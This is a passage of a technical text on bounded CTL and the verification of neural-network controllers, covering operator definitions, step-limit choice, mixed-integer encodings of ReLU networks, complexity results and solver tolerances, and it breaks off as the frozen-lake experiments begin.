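Bounded CTL builds the limit on the number of steps into the formulas themselves. Akintunde and colleagues define it by the grammar

$$\varphi ::= \alpha \mid \varphi\lor\varphi \mid \varphi\land\varphi \mid \mathrm{EX}^k\varphi \mid \mathrm{AX}^k\varphi,$$

where α is a strict linear inequality, as in CTL over the reals, and $k$ is a fixed whole number, at least 1. Whatever follows EX^k or AX^k has to hold exactly $k$ steps ahead. The language has no negation and no operator that can look arbitrarily far into the future.

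Atoms, "and" and "or" keep their usual meanings. For the other two operators, let $\pi = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ again range over the paths with $s_0 = s$:

$$\begin{aligned}
s \models \mathrm{EX}^k\varphi \quad &\text{exactly when} \quad \exists\pi:\ s_k \models \varphi,\\
s \models \mathrm{AX}^k\varphi \quad &\text{exactly when} \quad \forall\pi:\ s_k \models \varphi.
\end{aligned}$$

Akintunde and colleagues number the states of a path from 1, so their clauses, read literally, are off by one step. Their explanations in words make clear that they mean $k$ steps ahead. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) avoid the problem in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* by numbering the states from 0.

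EX^k means $k$ copies of EX in a row, and AX^k means $k$ copies of AX in a row. For example, EX³ p is EX EX EX p.

The *temporal depth* of a formula is the largest number of steps ahead that it can inspect. Kouvaros and colleagues define it inductively:

$$\begin{aligned}
td(\alpha) &= 0,\\
td(\varphi\lor\psi) = td(\varphi\land\psi) &= \max\big(td(\varphi),\, td(\psi)\big),\\
td(\mathrm{EX}^k\varphi) = td(\mathrm{AX}^k\varphi) &= k + td(\varphi).
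\end{aligned}$$

The formula AX²(p ∧ EX³ q), where p and q are atoms, therefore has depth 5. Nothing that happens after the fifth step can affect whether it is true.

### Real-Time CTL

The idea of numbered operators comes from Real-Time CTL, which *Quantitative temporal reasoning* (Emerson, Mok and colleagues, 1992) introduced for programs that must meet timing requirements. Ordinary CTL can require that an alarm eventually follows every fault, but it cannot require the alarm to come soon. Real-Time CTL lets the user attach a step limit to an operator, so AF^{≤5} p means that p is true within five steps on every path.

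In the nine-state version of the doorway model, where the first robot to arrive goes in first, a waiting robot always gets in. Real-Time CTL can also say how long it may have to wait. The formula

$$\mathrm{AG}\big(\mathrm{w1} \to \mathrm{AF}^{\le 4}\,\mathrm{c1}\big)$$

is true, but it becomes false if we replace 4 with 3. The longest wait begins when robot 1 arrives second. The system then passes through wc, wn and ww before robot 1 goes in. In the original eight-state model no limit makes the formula true, because robot 1 can wait for ever. The model checker NuSMV accepts formulas of this kind, and *Bounded CTL*, a page of its manual, gives the same pattern as its example, with each step counting as one unit of time.

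Real-Time CTL keeps negation and all the unlimited operators, so the formula above can put a limited AF inside an unlimited AG. Checking a formula on a finite model takes time proportional to the size of the formula and the size of the model, as with ordinary CTL.

On a finite model, raising the limit above the number of states has no further effect, a fact Emerson and Trefler (1999) use in *Parametric Quantitative Temporal Reasoning*. For EF, this holds because a shortest path to a goal never visits a state twice, so it has fewer steps than the model has states.

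Real-valued systems have no such upper bound. In the earlier example, the level doubles at each step, up to a maximum of 1. It takes one step to get above 0.9 from 0.5, seven steps from 0.01 and ten from 0.001. EF((1) > 0.9) is true at every level above 0, but for any step limit, some of these levels are too low to get above 0.9 in time. So bounded CTL can't express everything that CTL over the reals can.

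### Deriving "eventually", "always" and "until"

Akintunde and colleagues define limited versions of F, G and U as abbreviations. Two of them are simple lists:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EF}^k p \ &:=\ \mathrm{EX}^1 p \lor \cdots \lor \mathrm{EX}^k p,\\
\mathrm{AG}^k p \ &:=\ \mathrm{AX}^1 p \land \cdots \land \mathrm{AX}^k p.
\end{aligned}$$

If some path reaches p within $k$ steps, it does so at some step $i \le k$, so EX^i p is true. AG^k p requires p on every path at every step up to $k$, so checking it path by path is equivalent to checking it step by step.

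A list does not work for AF. Suppose we defined AF² p as AX¹ p ∨ AX² p. In the original doorway model, let p mean that a robot is inside, which is c1 ∨ c2. Four continuations of two steps are possible from wn:

| Steps 0, 1 and 2 | Robot inside at step 1 | Robot inside at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| wn, cn, nn | yes | no |
| wn, cn, cw | yes | yes |
| wn, ww, cw | no | yes |
| wn, ww, wc | no | yes |

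Every row contains a "yes", so a robot is certain to be inside at some time within two steps. But AX¹ p is false because of ww, and AX² p is false because of nn. Different paths may reach p at different times, whereas each AX^i p requires them all to satisfy p at the same time. The definition therefore has to be recursive:

$$\mathrm{AF}^1 p := \mathrm{AX}^1 p, \qquad \mathrm{AF}^k p := \mathrm{AX}^1\big(p \lor \mathrm{AF}^{k-1} p\big) \ \text{ for } k > 1.$$

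At wn, AF² p is now true. One successor, cn, satisfies p itself, and both successors of the other one, ww, satisfy p.

EG has the same problem in reverse. At wn, EX¹ ¬p is true because the doorway may be empty at step 1 (in ww), and EX² ¬p is true because it may be empty at step 2 (in nn). These states lie on different paths, and no single path keeps the doorway empty at both steps. The definition must make sure that the formula stays on one path:

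$$\mathrm{EG}^1 p := \mathrm{EX}^1 p, \qquad \mathrm{EG}^k p := \mathrm{EX}^1\big(p \land \mathrm{EG}^{k-1} p\big) \ \text{ for } k > 1.$$

Bounded until is recursive too:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{E}[p\,\mathrm{U}^1 q] \ &:=\ q \lor (p \land \mathrm{EX}^1 q),\\
\mathrm{E}[p\,\mathrm{U}^k q] \ &:=\ q \lor \big(p \land \mathrm{EX}^1\,\mathrm{E}[p\,\mathrm{U}^{k-1} q]\big) \ \text{ for } k > 1.
\end{aligned}$$

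Replacing E with A throughout gives A[p U^k q].

These abbreviations treat the present state inconsistently. Bounded until includes it, since the formula is true if q is true now. EF^k, AF^k, EG^k and AG^k start at step 1 and ignore the present state, unlike the operators of ordinary CTL and Real-Time CTL. For example, c1 is true at cw because robot 1 is inside, but it is false at nw, the only successor. EF¹ c1 is therefore false at cw, while the Real-Time CTL formula EF^{≤1} c1 is true. A user who wants a safety requirement to cover the initial states must write safe ∧ AG^k safe.

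### At step k or up to step k

AX^k safe requires safety only at step $k$, while AG^k safe requires it at every step from 1 to $k$. At ww, AX² ¬c1 is true because two steps later the system is in nw or wn, but AG² ¬c1 is false because robot 1 may be inside at step 1. Similarly, an aircraft that enters a danger zone at step 3 and leaves it at step 5 can satisfy AX⁶ safe. The aircraft specification of Akintunde and colleagues has the form AX^k, so satisfying it at $k = 6$ does not show whether the aircraft was safe at steps 1 to 5.

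The difference also matters for goals. One of their formulas for the frozen lake is

$$\mathrm{AX}^1\text{safe} \land \cdots \land \mathrm{AX}^{k-1}\text{safe} \land \mathrm{AX}^k\text{goal}.$$

The formula requires the agent to avoid the holes for $k-1$ steps and be on the goal tile at exactly step $k$. A run does not end when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent may arrive early, slip off the tile and violate the formula. The formula A[safe U^k goal] expresses the requirement to reach the goal by step $k$.

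The patterns for ordinary CTL requirements carry over with a limit on each operator:

| Requirement | Bounded formula | Temporal depth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG^k safe | $k$ |
| Possible reachability | EF^k goal | $k$ |
| Guaranteed reachability | AF^k goal | $k$ |
| Response | AG^k(request → AF^m served) | $k + m$ |
| Recoverability | AG^k EF^m home | $k + m$ |

The depths hold when "safe", "goal" and the other conditions contain no temporal operators. In the response pattern, a request at step $k$ still has the full $m$ steps to be answered, but the formula does not cover a request at step $k+1$.

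AG^k safe can be written as the list AX safe ∧ AX² safe ∧ ... ∧ AX^k safe, but the equivalent nested formula AX(safe ∧ AX(safe ∧ ... )) is better because it is shorter. For k = 10, the list contains 55 copies of AX when each AXⁱ is written out as i copies, while the nested formula contains ten. Akintunde and colleagues use the nested form in their lake experiments.

### Requirements without negation

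The response pattern contains an implication, which is an abbreviation for "not request, or served", and bounded CTL has no "not". For most of a formula this doesn't matter, because the grammar contains the opposite of every operator:

$$\neg(\varphi\land\psi) \equiv \neg\varphi\lor\neg\psi, \qquad \neg(\varphi\lor\psi) \equiv \neg\varphi\land\neg\psi,$$

$$\neg\mathrm{EX}^k\varphi \equiv \mathrm{AX}^k\neg\varphi, \qquad \neg\mathrm{AX}^k\varphi \equiv \mathrm{EX}^k\neg\varphi.$$

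With these laws we can push a negation inwards until it stands directly in front of an atom, where it turns a strict inequality into a non-strict one. For example, the negation of (1) > 100 is (1) ≤ 100, which is not an atom of bounded CTL. Joining atoms with "and" and "or" can't express it either, since a region built from strict inequalities in this way never contains its boundary points.

The restriction exists because the checker searches for an initial state that satisfies the negation of the specification, and its solver accepts only non-strict inequalities. If all atoms in the specification are strict, all atoms in its negation are non-strict. Kouvaros and colleagues leave negation out of their language for the same reason.

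Anyone who writes an implication must therefore decide what happens on the boundary, and the decision can change the result. In the tank, a level below 0.5 is always below 1 at the next step, because rain adds at most 0.5. So the implication

$$(1) < 0.5 \ \to\ \mathrm{AX}^1\big((1) < 1\big)$$

is true at every level. Without the arrow it becomes (1) ≥ 0.5 ∨ AX¹((1) < 1), and the first inequality has to be made strict. If we write (1) > 0.5, the formula is false at exactly 0.5, where rain brings the level to exactly 1. A checker would report this single level as a counterexample, although the original requirement holds there. If we write (1) > 0.499 instead, the formula is true everywhere, but it no longer requires anything of levels between 0.499 and 0.5.

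In their conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues suggest the second kind of replacement, replacing $e \ge c$ with $e > c - \varepsilon$, where ε is a small positive number. They note that this makes the method incomplete, since the check can miss a violation smaller than ε. For a safety requirement, the stricter replacement is usually better, because a pass guarantees the original requirement and an engineer can inspect any failure to see whether it occurs only on the boundary.

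The problem does not arise when a component takes only a few separate values. On the lake, for example, "the agent is not on tile 5" is written as (5) < 0.5.

### The tank with different limits

In the tank, each step cuts the level to at most 1 metre and then adds half a metre if it rains. Suppose the level starts at 0. After one step it is 0 or 0.5, after two steps 0, 0.5 or 1, and after three steps 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5. So AG²((1) < 1.4) is true at 0, but AG³((1) < 1.4) is false. The counterexample is the run 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, in which it rains at every step.

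The full system may start at any level from 0 to 1, so whether a formula is true depends on the starting level as well as the step limit.

| k | AG^k((1) < 1.4) is true from | EF^k((1) > 1.2) is true from | AF^k((1) > 1.2) is true from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | levels below 0.9 | levels above 0.7 | no level |
| 2 | levels below 0.4 | levels above 0.2 | no level |
| 3 | no level | every level | no level |

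A formula must be true from every initial state, so the tank satisfies EF³((1) > 1.2) but not EF²((1) > 1.2). If the level starts at 0.1, for instance, two steps of rain raise it only to 1.1. AG^k((1) < 1.4) already fails at $k = 1$, because one step of rain raises a level of 0.9 or more to at least 1.4.

AF^k((1) > 1.2) fails for every $k$, not just the three in the table, because it may never rain. A checker that tried one limit after another would keep reporting failures but never establish this, because after each failure the formula could still hold at the next limit.

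Only some results for limited formulas carry over to unlimited ones. If AG^k p fails, so does AG p, and if EF^k p or AF^k p is true, so is the unlimited version. But AG p can still fail when AG^k p is true, and EF p can still be true when EF^k p fails, as in the tank example with $k = 2$.

### Reasons for limiting the steps

The most basic reason for the step limit is that checking unbounded formulas on these systems is undecidable, whereas a solver can always decide a bounded formula, even when there are infinitely many initial states.

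Ouaknine and Worrell (2010), in *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification*, make a similar case for real-time systems, where events can happen at any moment rather than at numbered steps. They study finite automata with clocks. It is undecidable whether every timed behaviour of one such automaton is also a behaviour of another, and the proof depends on having unlimited time to encode arbitrarily long Turing machine computations. If all behaviours must end by a fixed time, the problem becomes decidable, although it can still require doubly exponential memory. This restriction limits time but not the number of events, since any number of events can fit into one second. If every step of a controller takes the same amount of time, limiting the steps also limits the time.

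Akintunde and colleagues also hope to find errors early. They cite experience with *bounded model checking*, a family of methods that search for errors within a limited number of steps. In that experience, bugs often appear soon after the start, but it comes largely from conventional hardware and software, so it is weaker support for learned controllers. A network that makes a small steering error at every step might pass a 20-step check and leave the road at step 50. When AG^k safe does fail, the counterexample has at most $k$ steps, so an engineer can replay it and see what the network did at each one.

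The argument from deadlines is that some tasks have a natural end, and what happens afterwards does not affect whether they succeeded. This holds wherever errors tend to occur. Ouaknine and Worrell give the examples of a communication protocol whose runs should finish within a known time and flight-control software that restarts after each flight. A bounded formula can state the whole requirement for such systems. Ouaknine and Worrell accept that other systems need unbounded analysis. If a heating controller runs for years, a bounded result can show that it is safe for its whole life only with a further argument.

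### Choosing k

If the requirement mentions a period of time, $k$ is that period divided by the length of a step. In the aircraft example of Akintunde and colleagues, one step is one second, and the encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so covering the whole approach would take $k = 25$. Their checks go up to $k = 10$, which covers the first ten seconds.

The length of a step also determines which violations the check can detect. A formula describes the system only at whole steps, so a fast vehicle may pass through a narrow obstacle between two steps and still satisfy AG^k safe. Shorter steps reduce this risk, but halving the step length doubles the $k$ needed to cover the same period.

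For a task with a goal, $k$ should allow at least enough steps to reach the goal. On the lake, the agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid and the goal is in the opposite corner, four moves away. AF^k goal is false for every $k$ below 4, whatever the network does, so checking it with such a $k$ does not test the network. A suitable $k$ is larger than 4, because the agent may slip and need extra moves.

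Computing time often sets a lower limit than either of these considerations. With three successors per state, the computation tree has up to 59,049 nodes on its tenth level. The constraint problem for a formula need not include every node. If every path quantifier in the specification is A, as in AG^k safe, one encoding grows only in proportion to $k$ and the branching factor $b$. If the specification uses E, as in EF^k goal, the encoding may grow in proportion to $k \cdot b^k$.

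A small encoding can still take a long time to solve. In the lake experiments, one of the procedures used by Akintunde and colleagues proved safety in about 10 seconds for $k = 8$, 33 seconds for $k = 9$ and 111 seconds for $k = 10$. If the time kept tripling, $k = 15$ would take more than seven hours.

A practical approach is to start with $k = 1$ and raise it until a check fails, the limit covers the whole task or time runs out. For AG^k safe, the first failure gives a counterexample of the shortest possible length, and the check also fails at every larger limit. For EF^k goal and AF^k goal, once the check succeeds, it also succeeds at every larger limit. For AX^k safe, the result at one $k$ doesn't determine the result at larger ones, so each $k$ needs its own check.

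When time runs out first, readers need both the $k$ reached and the length of a step to interpret the result. "Safe for ten steps" means ten seconds for the aircraft but half a second for a robot that acts twenty times a second.

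## Translating bounded formulas into mixed-integer constraints

To check a bounded formula, Akintunde and colleagues search for a counterexample. They write down everything that would have to be true of one as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a list of linear equations and non-strict inequalities over variables, some of which may take only whole-number values. A solver then either finds values that satisfy the whole list or establishes that there are none. For a specification φ, the procedure is:

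1. Negate φ.
2. Push the negation inwards until it reaches the atoms.
3. Add the condition that the state is an initial state.
4. Translate the result into constraints.
5. Run the solver.

A solution contains an initial state from which φ is false. If the constraints are *infeasible*, meaning they have no solution, then no initial state violates φ, so the system satisfies it.

Take the tank and the specification AX¹((1) < 1.4), "after one step the level is certain to be below 1.4 metres". The first two steps of the procedure give EX¹((1) ≥ 1.4). The third adds the initial levels:

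$$(1) \ge 0 \ \land\ (1) \le 1 \ \land\ \mathrm{EX}^1\big((1) \ge 1.4\big).$$

Let $x$ be the level now, $y$ the level after one step and $r$ the amount the agent drains. Two binary variables represent the weather: $\delta_1 = 1$ means it stays dry and $\delta_2 = 1$ means it rains.

$$\begin{aligned}
&0 \le x \le 1, \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\\
&(\delta_1 = 1) \Rightarrow y = x - r,\\
&(\delta_2 = 1) \Rightarrow y = x - r + 0.5,\\
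&\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 1, \qquad y \ge 1.4.
\end{aligned}$$

The lines with arrows are *indicator constraints*, which apply only when the binary variable has the stated value. The major commercial solvers accept them directly.

Since $x$ is at most 1, the agent drains nothing and $r$ is 0. If it stays dry, $y$ equals $x$ and cannot reach 1.4. If it rains, $y$ is $x + 0.5$, which is at least 1.4 when $x$ is at least 0.9. The counterexamples are the initial levels from 0.9 to 1, all with $d = 0.5$. A solver returns just one of them, such as $x = 0.95$. An engineer can find the lower end of the range by having the solver minimize $x$.

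### Four constraints for each ReLU

The equation $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is not linear, so it needs a translation of its own. Let $z$ be the number that enters a ReLU node, called its *pre-activation*, and suppose that $z$ always lies between two known numbers $l$ and $u$, with $l \le 0 \le u$. With one binary variable δ, four linear constraints make $r$ equal to $\max(0, z)$:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,\delta, \qquad r \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

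If δ is 1, the last constraint becomes $r \le z$. Together with the second, it forces $r = z$, and the first then requires $z$ to be non-negative, so the node is on. If δ is 0, the third constraint becomes $r \le 0$, which forces $r = 0$ and requires $z$ to be zero or negative, so the node is off. In each case the bound $l$ or $u$ makes the remaining constraint too weak to exclude anything.

At the tank's first step, $z = x - 1$ lies between −1 and 0, so the node is never on and the binary variable is unnecessary. The second step does need it. The level $y$ can now be anything from 0 to 1.5, so $z = y - 1$ lies in [−1, 0.5] and the constraints are

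$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge y - 1, \qquad r \le 0.5\,\delta, \qquad r \le (y - 1) + (1 - \delta).$$

| Level y | z | If δ = 0 | If δ = 1 | Amount drained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | r = 0 | impossible: r would have to be at least 0 and at most −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | r = 0 | r = 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | impossible: r would have to be at least 0.3 and at most 0 | r = 0.3 | 0.3 |

The bounds must include every value that $z$ can take. If we set $u$ to 0.2 instead of 0.5, then at a level of 1.3 the constraints would require $r$ to be at least 0.3 and at most 0.2. The program would therefore exclude every run that passes through such a level, and the solver might report that a specification holds when one of those runs violates it.

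Bounds that are too wide do not change the answer but make it harder to find. Solvers typically begin with an easier problem, the *relaxation*, in which δ may be any number from 0 to 1. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the original. Otherwise the solver may have to pick a binary variable, try 0 and 1 separately, and repeat this for other variables. For a node with $z = 0$, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1/3 when the bounds are −1 and 0.5, but any output from 0 to 5 when they are −10 and 10. The relaxation with wider bounds rules out much less, so the solver has to split more cases.

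Simple interval arithmetic gives correct bounds but loses precision at every step. After the tank's first step, $y$ is between 0 and 1.5 and $r$ is between 0 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, the next level, $y - r + d$, could be anything from −0.5 to 2, although its true range is 0 to 1.5. The computed range is too wide because it doesn't account for the agent draining water only when the level is high. VenMAS, Akintunde and colleagues' tool, reduces this loss inside the network by carrying linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, and uses interval arithmetic for the other constraints. Hosseini and colleagues later used tighter bounds to fix the values of many binary variables before the solver starts.

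### Strict specifications and closed initial sets

The solver does not accept strict inequalities, which is why the atoms that the procedure negates have to be strict.

Suppose we instead check AX¹((1) ≤ 1.5), which is true of the tank. Its negation contains (1) > 1.5, which we cannot pass to the solver. If we passed (1) ≥ 1.5, the solver would return $x = 1$ with rain, but that run ends at exactly 1.5 metres and does not violate the specification.

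The procedure does not negate the condition on initial states, so that condition must already be non-strict. Akintunde and colleagues therefore require the initial set to be *closed*, meaning it contains all its boundary points. If the tank could start at any level below 1 but not at 1 itself, AX¹((1) < 1.5) would be true. But the constraints could only express $x \le 1$, and the solver would again return $x = 1$.

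Although strict constraints are not allowed, we can test them by having the solver maximise a quantity. To test whether $y > 1.5$ is possible, we write $y \ge 1.5 + t$ and maximise $t$. The level can exceed 1.5 exactly when the largest $t$ is positive. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses a similar device in a proof. For the tank, the largest $t$ is 0, so AX¹((1) ≤ 1.5) holds. However, a solver that works with rounded numbers cannot reliably tell 0 from a tiny positive $t$, so this method helps more in theory than in practice.

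### One program for the whole formula

The *monolithic encoding* turns a formula of any shape into a single MILP. It first writes EX^k and AX^k as $k$ copies of EX or AX. It also uses a set of constraints $C_i(x, y)$, which hold when state $y$ is the $i$-th possible successor of state $x$. This set contains the ReLU constraints for the agent's network and the constraints for one of the environment's $b$ possible responses. The encoding then follows the structure of the formula.

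| Formula at state x | Constraints |
|---|---|
| atom | the inequality itself, applied to the components of x |
| φ ∧ ψ | all the constraints for φ at x and all those for ψ at x |
| φ ∨ ψ | a new binary variable, which switches on the constraints for φ if it is 1 and those for ψ if it is 0 |
| EX φ | a new state y, and b binary variables of which exactly one is 1; if it is the i-th, then $C_i(x, y)$ applies; the constraints for φ apply to y |
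| AX φ | b new states $y_1, \ldots, y_b$, with $C_i(x, y_i)$ for each; the constraints for φ apply to every one of them |

For EX, the solver chooses the successor, so one copy of the constraints for φ is enough. AX requires φ at every successor, so it needs $b$ copies. If φ itself begins with AX, each copy contains another $b$ copies, and so on.

Let $|S|$ be the size of the description of the agent and environment. A formula with temporal depth $k$ produces a program whose size is of order $k \cdot b \cdot |S|$ if it has no AX, but can be of order $k \cdot b^k \cdot |S|$ if it does. For ten steps and three successors, EX¹⁰ p uses 30 sets of constraints $C_i$, while AX¹⁰ p uses 88,572.

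The procedure encodes the negated specification, so these sizes apply to the opposite quantifier in the original. Take safety for two steps, with "safe" standing for (1) < 1.4:

$$\neg\,\mathrm{AX}\big(\text{safe} \land \mathrm{AX}\,\text{safe}\big) \ \equiv\ \mathrm{EX}\big((1) \ge 1.4 \ \lor\ \mathrm{EX}\,(1) \ge 1.4\big).$$

Negation turns each AX into EX and the "and" into "or". The same happens for any number of steps, so the negation of bounded safety never contains AX and the program stays small. Bounded response requirements have this advantage too, because all their path quantifiers are A.

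Possible reachability has the opposite problem, because no single run is enough to prove a violation. For example, the tank violates EF²((1) > 1.2) when it starts at 0.1. The negation, AX((1) ≤ 1.2 ∧ AX (1) ≤ 1.2), requires the solver to produce the entire tree of possibilities. From 0.1 the level can go to 0.1 or 0.6 after one step, and to 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 or 1.1 after two. The solution lists all six of these states, and none is above 1.2.

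In a specification that mixes quantifiers, only the operators that become AX multiply the number of copies. The negation of AG¹⁰ EF² home ("for the next ten steps, home stays within two steps' reach") has ten nested EX operators, each followed by a tree two steps deep. With three successors, it uses 150 sets of $C_i$. EF¹² home has the same temporal depth but uses 797,160 sets.

The rules for EX and AX assume that every state has exactly $b$ successors, but some states may have fewer. Akintunde and colleagues add dummy successors to make up the difference. They also add a state component that is 0 in dummy states and 1 in real ones, and they add to each atom of the specification the condition that this component is above 0.9. This works for EX but not for AX. Every atom is false in a dummy state, so AX¹ p is false wherever there is a dummy successor, even if p is true at all the real successors.

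Listing a real successor more than once avoids the problem, since duplicates don't change whether a property holds in some successor or in all successors. Akintunde and colleagues' aircraft model already does this. When the pilot is complying with the current instruction, the three possible accelerations are all zero and lead to the same state. The error in the lemma therefore does not affect their aircraft checks.

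### Many smaller programs

In the monolithic encoding, the solver makes all the choices that "or" and EX create. The *compositional encoding* enumerates those choices in advance and produces a separate MILP for each combination. The specification is true if and only if all of these MILPs are infeasible.

For AX¹((1) < 1.4) in the tank, there are two programs, one with rain and one without. The program without rain is infeasible, and the solutions of the one with rain range from 0.9 to 1.

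The rules again follow the structure of the formula. For φ ∨ ψ, the encoding takes all the programs for φ and all those for ψ. For φ ∧ ψ, it combines each program for φ with each program for ψ. For EX φ, it creates $b$ versions of each program for φ, one for each possible successor. For AX φ, it merges one program for φ from each of the $b$ successors, in every possible combination.

The programs are independent, so computers can solve them in parallel and stop as soon as one has a solution. This works well for bugs that many runs reach within a few steps. A proof takes more work because the procedure has to show that every program has no solution. For a specification AX^k p with three successors per state and a single atom p, there are $3^k$ programs, or 59,049 for ten steps.

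The number of programs can grow faster than exponentially in the temporal depth when the negated formula alternates AX and EX, although Akintunde and colleagues describe it as exponential. If φ has $N$ programs and each state has $b$ successors, AX φ has $N^b$ programs. With three successors, EX p has 3 programs, AX EX p has 27, EX AX EX p has 81, and AX EX AX EX p, at depth four, has 531,441.

VenMAS avoids this case because its compositional version accepts only negated formulas without AX, that is, specifications whose path quantifiers are all A. It also creates the programs one at a time and adds them to a queue, which eight worker processes share by default, so solving can begin before all the programs have been created. The conference version of the method has to hold the full set in memory before solving begins.

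Choosing the successors in advance also gives tighter bounds. In the tank's monolithic program, the level after one step lies between 0 and 1.5. In the compositional encoding, it lies between 0 and 1 in dry weather and between 0.5 and 1.5 in rain. The dry range contradicts (1) ≥ 1.4, and VenMAS discards such a program without calling the solver. The running times on the lake and the aircraft show that neither encoding is always faster.

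### How hard the problem is

A proposed counterexample to a bounded safety requirement is easy to check. It consists of an initial state and the environment's response at each step, so we can run the system to see whether it reaches an unsafe state. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind belong to the class coNP. Akintunde and colleagues show that checking bounded safety is *coNP-complete*, meaning that it is in this class and is as hard as anything in it. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. The result assumes that $k$ adds its full value to the input size, as if the formula wrote out every step.

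An initial state is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so a counterexample is a short proof only if some violating state has a short description. If there is a violating state, there is one with a short description, because any MILP with rational coefficients that has a solution has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program.

The claim that the problem is coNP-hard relies on a theorem, published by Katz and colleagues in 2017, that deciding whether some permitted input to a single network leads to a given set of outputs is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in the proof. It did not limit the number of digits in the input, and its encoding of "true" and "false" as real numbers also allowed numbers that stood for neither. They repaired both gaps, so the theorem stands, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one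 hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU nodes is fixed, however, a program can solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every on-off pattern of the nodes and solving a linear program for each.

The upper bound on complexity is higher for bounded CTL as a whole. The monolithic program can be exponentially large, so its solutions can be exponentially long. This puts the problem in coNEXPTIME, where checking the proof of a "no" answer may take exponential time.

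The known lower limit is PSPACE-hardness. Akintunde and colleagues prove it with *quantified Boolean formulas*, in which "for all" or "there is" stands in front of each true-or-false variable. Determining whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An example is

$$\forall p\ \exists q:\ (p \lor q) \land (\neg p \lor \neg q),$$

which is true because $q$ can always be the opposite of $p$. In the corresponding system, the state has a component for each variable, initially −1 for "not set", and one more for the number of satisfied clauses (the parts in brackets). The agent's network selects the first variable that is not set, and the environment sets it to 0 or 1. When all the variables have values, the network counts the satisfied clauses and the environment records the number.

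The possible runs form a tree with one level for each variable. "For all" becomes AX and "there is" becomes EX, so the example turns into

$$\mathrm{AX}\,\mathrm{EX}\,\mathrm{AX}\big((3) > 1.5\big).$$

The first step sets $p$, the second sets $q$ and the third records the count. The third step has only one possible result, so EX would work there too. If $p$ is 0, the environment can set $q$ to 1, and if $p$ is 1, it can set $q$ to 0. Either way, both clauses are satisfied, so the specification is true. If we start with EX AX instead, the specification is false because no single value of $p$ works for both values of $q$.

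This system has only one initial state, and for such systems polynomial memory is also enough to check any bounded formula, because a program can explore the tree one path at a time. The uncertainty about the exact complexity therefore comes from searching infinitely many initial states. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2023) reports the same upper and lower complexity bounds for a bounded version of alternating-time temporal logic.

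### What the translation assumes

The translation assumes piecewise-linear dynamics, finitely many successors and a closed initial set. Each assumption leaves some complications.

A piecewise-linear function may jump between its pieces, and non-strict constraints allow either piece's value at the jump. Suppose an agent chooses whichever of two actions has the higher score. The constraints can require the chosen action's score to be at least as high as the other's, but they allow either action when the scores are equal, even though the real agent will choose only one. For a specification that uses only A, this extra behaviour can cause a false alarm but cannot cause a violation to be missed.

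The encoding of AX lists every successor, so there must be finitely many, but the encoding of EX does not require this. If the rain could add any amount from 0 to half a metre, we could make $d$ a real variable with $0 \le d \le 0.5$ and let the solver choose its value. We could then still check safety, even though each state would have infinitely many successors. Hosseini and colleagues allow such environments in their work on LTL, where specifications concern all paths and counterexamples are single runs.

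The ReLU constraints need bounds $l$ and $u$, which a closed initial set may not provide. For example, the set of all levels from 0 upwards is closed but gives no upper bound $u$. Sälzer and Lange note that suitable bounds are guaranteed only when the specification limits every input. Indicator constraints do not require the user to supply $l$ and $u$, though engineers usually give a range for each component anyway.

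### Solver tolerance

Akintunde and colleagues describe their method as sound and complete, with no false positives or false negatives. This is correct for a solver that computes with exact real numbers, but VenMAS uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that by default allows constraints to be violated by up to $10^{-6}$. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, it also allows a variable that should be a whole number to be off by up to $10^{-5}$.

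These errors can grow over several steps. For example, if the system whose level doubles at each step, up to a maximum of 1, starts at exactly 0, its level stays at 0 and AX²⁰((1) < 0.9) is true. But the tolerance allows the solver to treat a starting level of 0.000001 as 0. After twenty doublings, that level reaches the maximum of 1, so the solver could report a violation that does not exist.

Because the solver accepts values of δ that are only close to whole numbers, a switched-off ReLU node can have a nonzero output. If δ is 0.000009, for example, the solver may accept it as 0. The constraint $r \le u\,\delta$ then keeps the node's output below 0.000005 when $u = 0.5$, but allows an output of 0.09 when $u = 10{,}000$. Tight bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

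VenMAS prints the states and actions of the run it found, so engineers can easily detect a false alarm by running the network from the same initial state and checking whether the violation happens. They have no such test for a false proof, where the solver reports that the constraints are infeasible although a counterexample exists.

Tightening the tolerance only partly solves the problem. According to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol*, the smallest permitted value is $10^{-9}$, and a tighter setting can greatly increase the number of iterations on numerically difficult models. According to *Feasibility*, a manual page for AIMMS, modelling software that uses Gurobi, too low a setting can also make the solver wrongly conclude that a problem is infeasible, which here would be a false proof.

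A safety margin gives some protection against rounding error. An engineer who needs 100 feet of separation between two aircraft can check for 101. If the solver proves the stricter requirement, any counterexample to the original would have to violate the stricter one by at least a foot, so a rounding error of a millionth of a foot is unlikely to have hidden it. This is still not a guarantee, because the margin has to be larger than the error after the last step. As the doubling example shows, that error depends on how much the system magnifies small differences along the way.

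## Results on two neural controllers

Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on the frozen lake and on an aircraft collision avoidance system. They used VenMAS, an open-source tool distributed by Imperial College London and formerly called NANESVerify. VenMAS can use the monolithic encoding (one large constraint program) or the compositional encoding (many smaller ones, solved one at a time or in parallel). Each check could run for up to one hour on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Solvers and processors have improved since these results appeared in 2021, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the running times.

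### The frozen lake

The agent starts on tile 1 of this grid:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}
1\ \text{(start)} & 2 & 3\ \text{(hole)}\\
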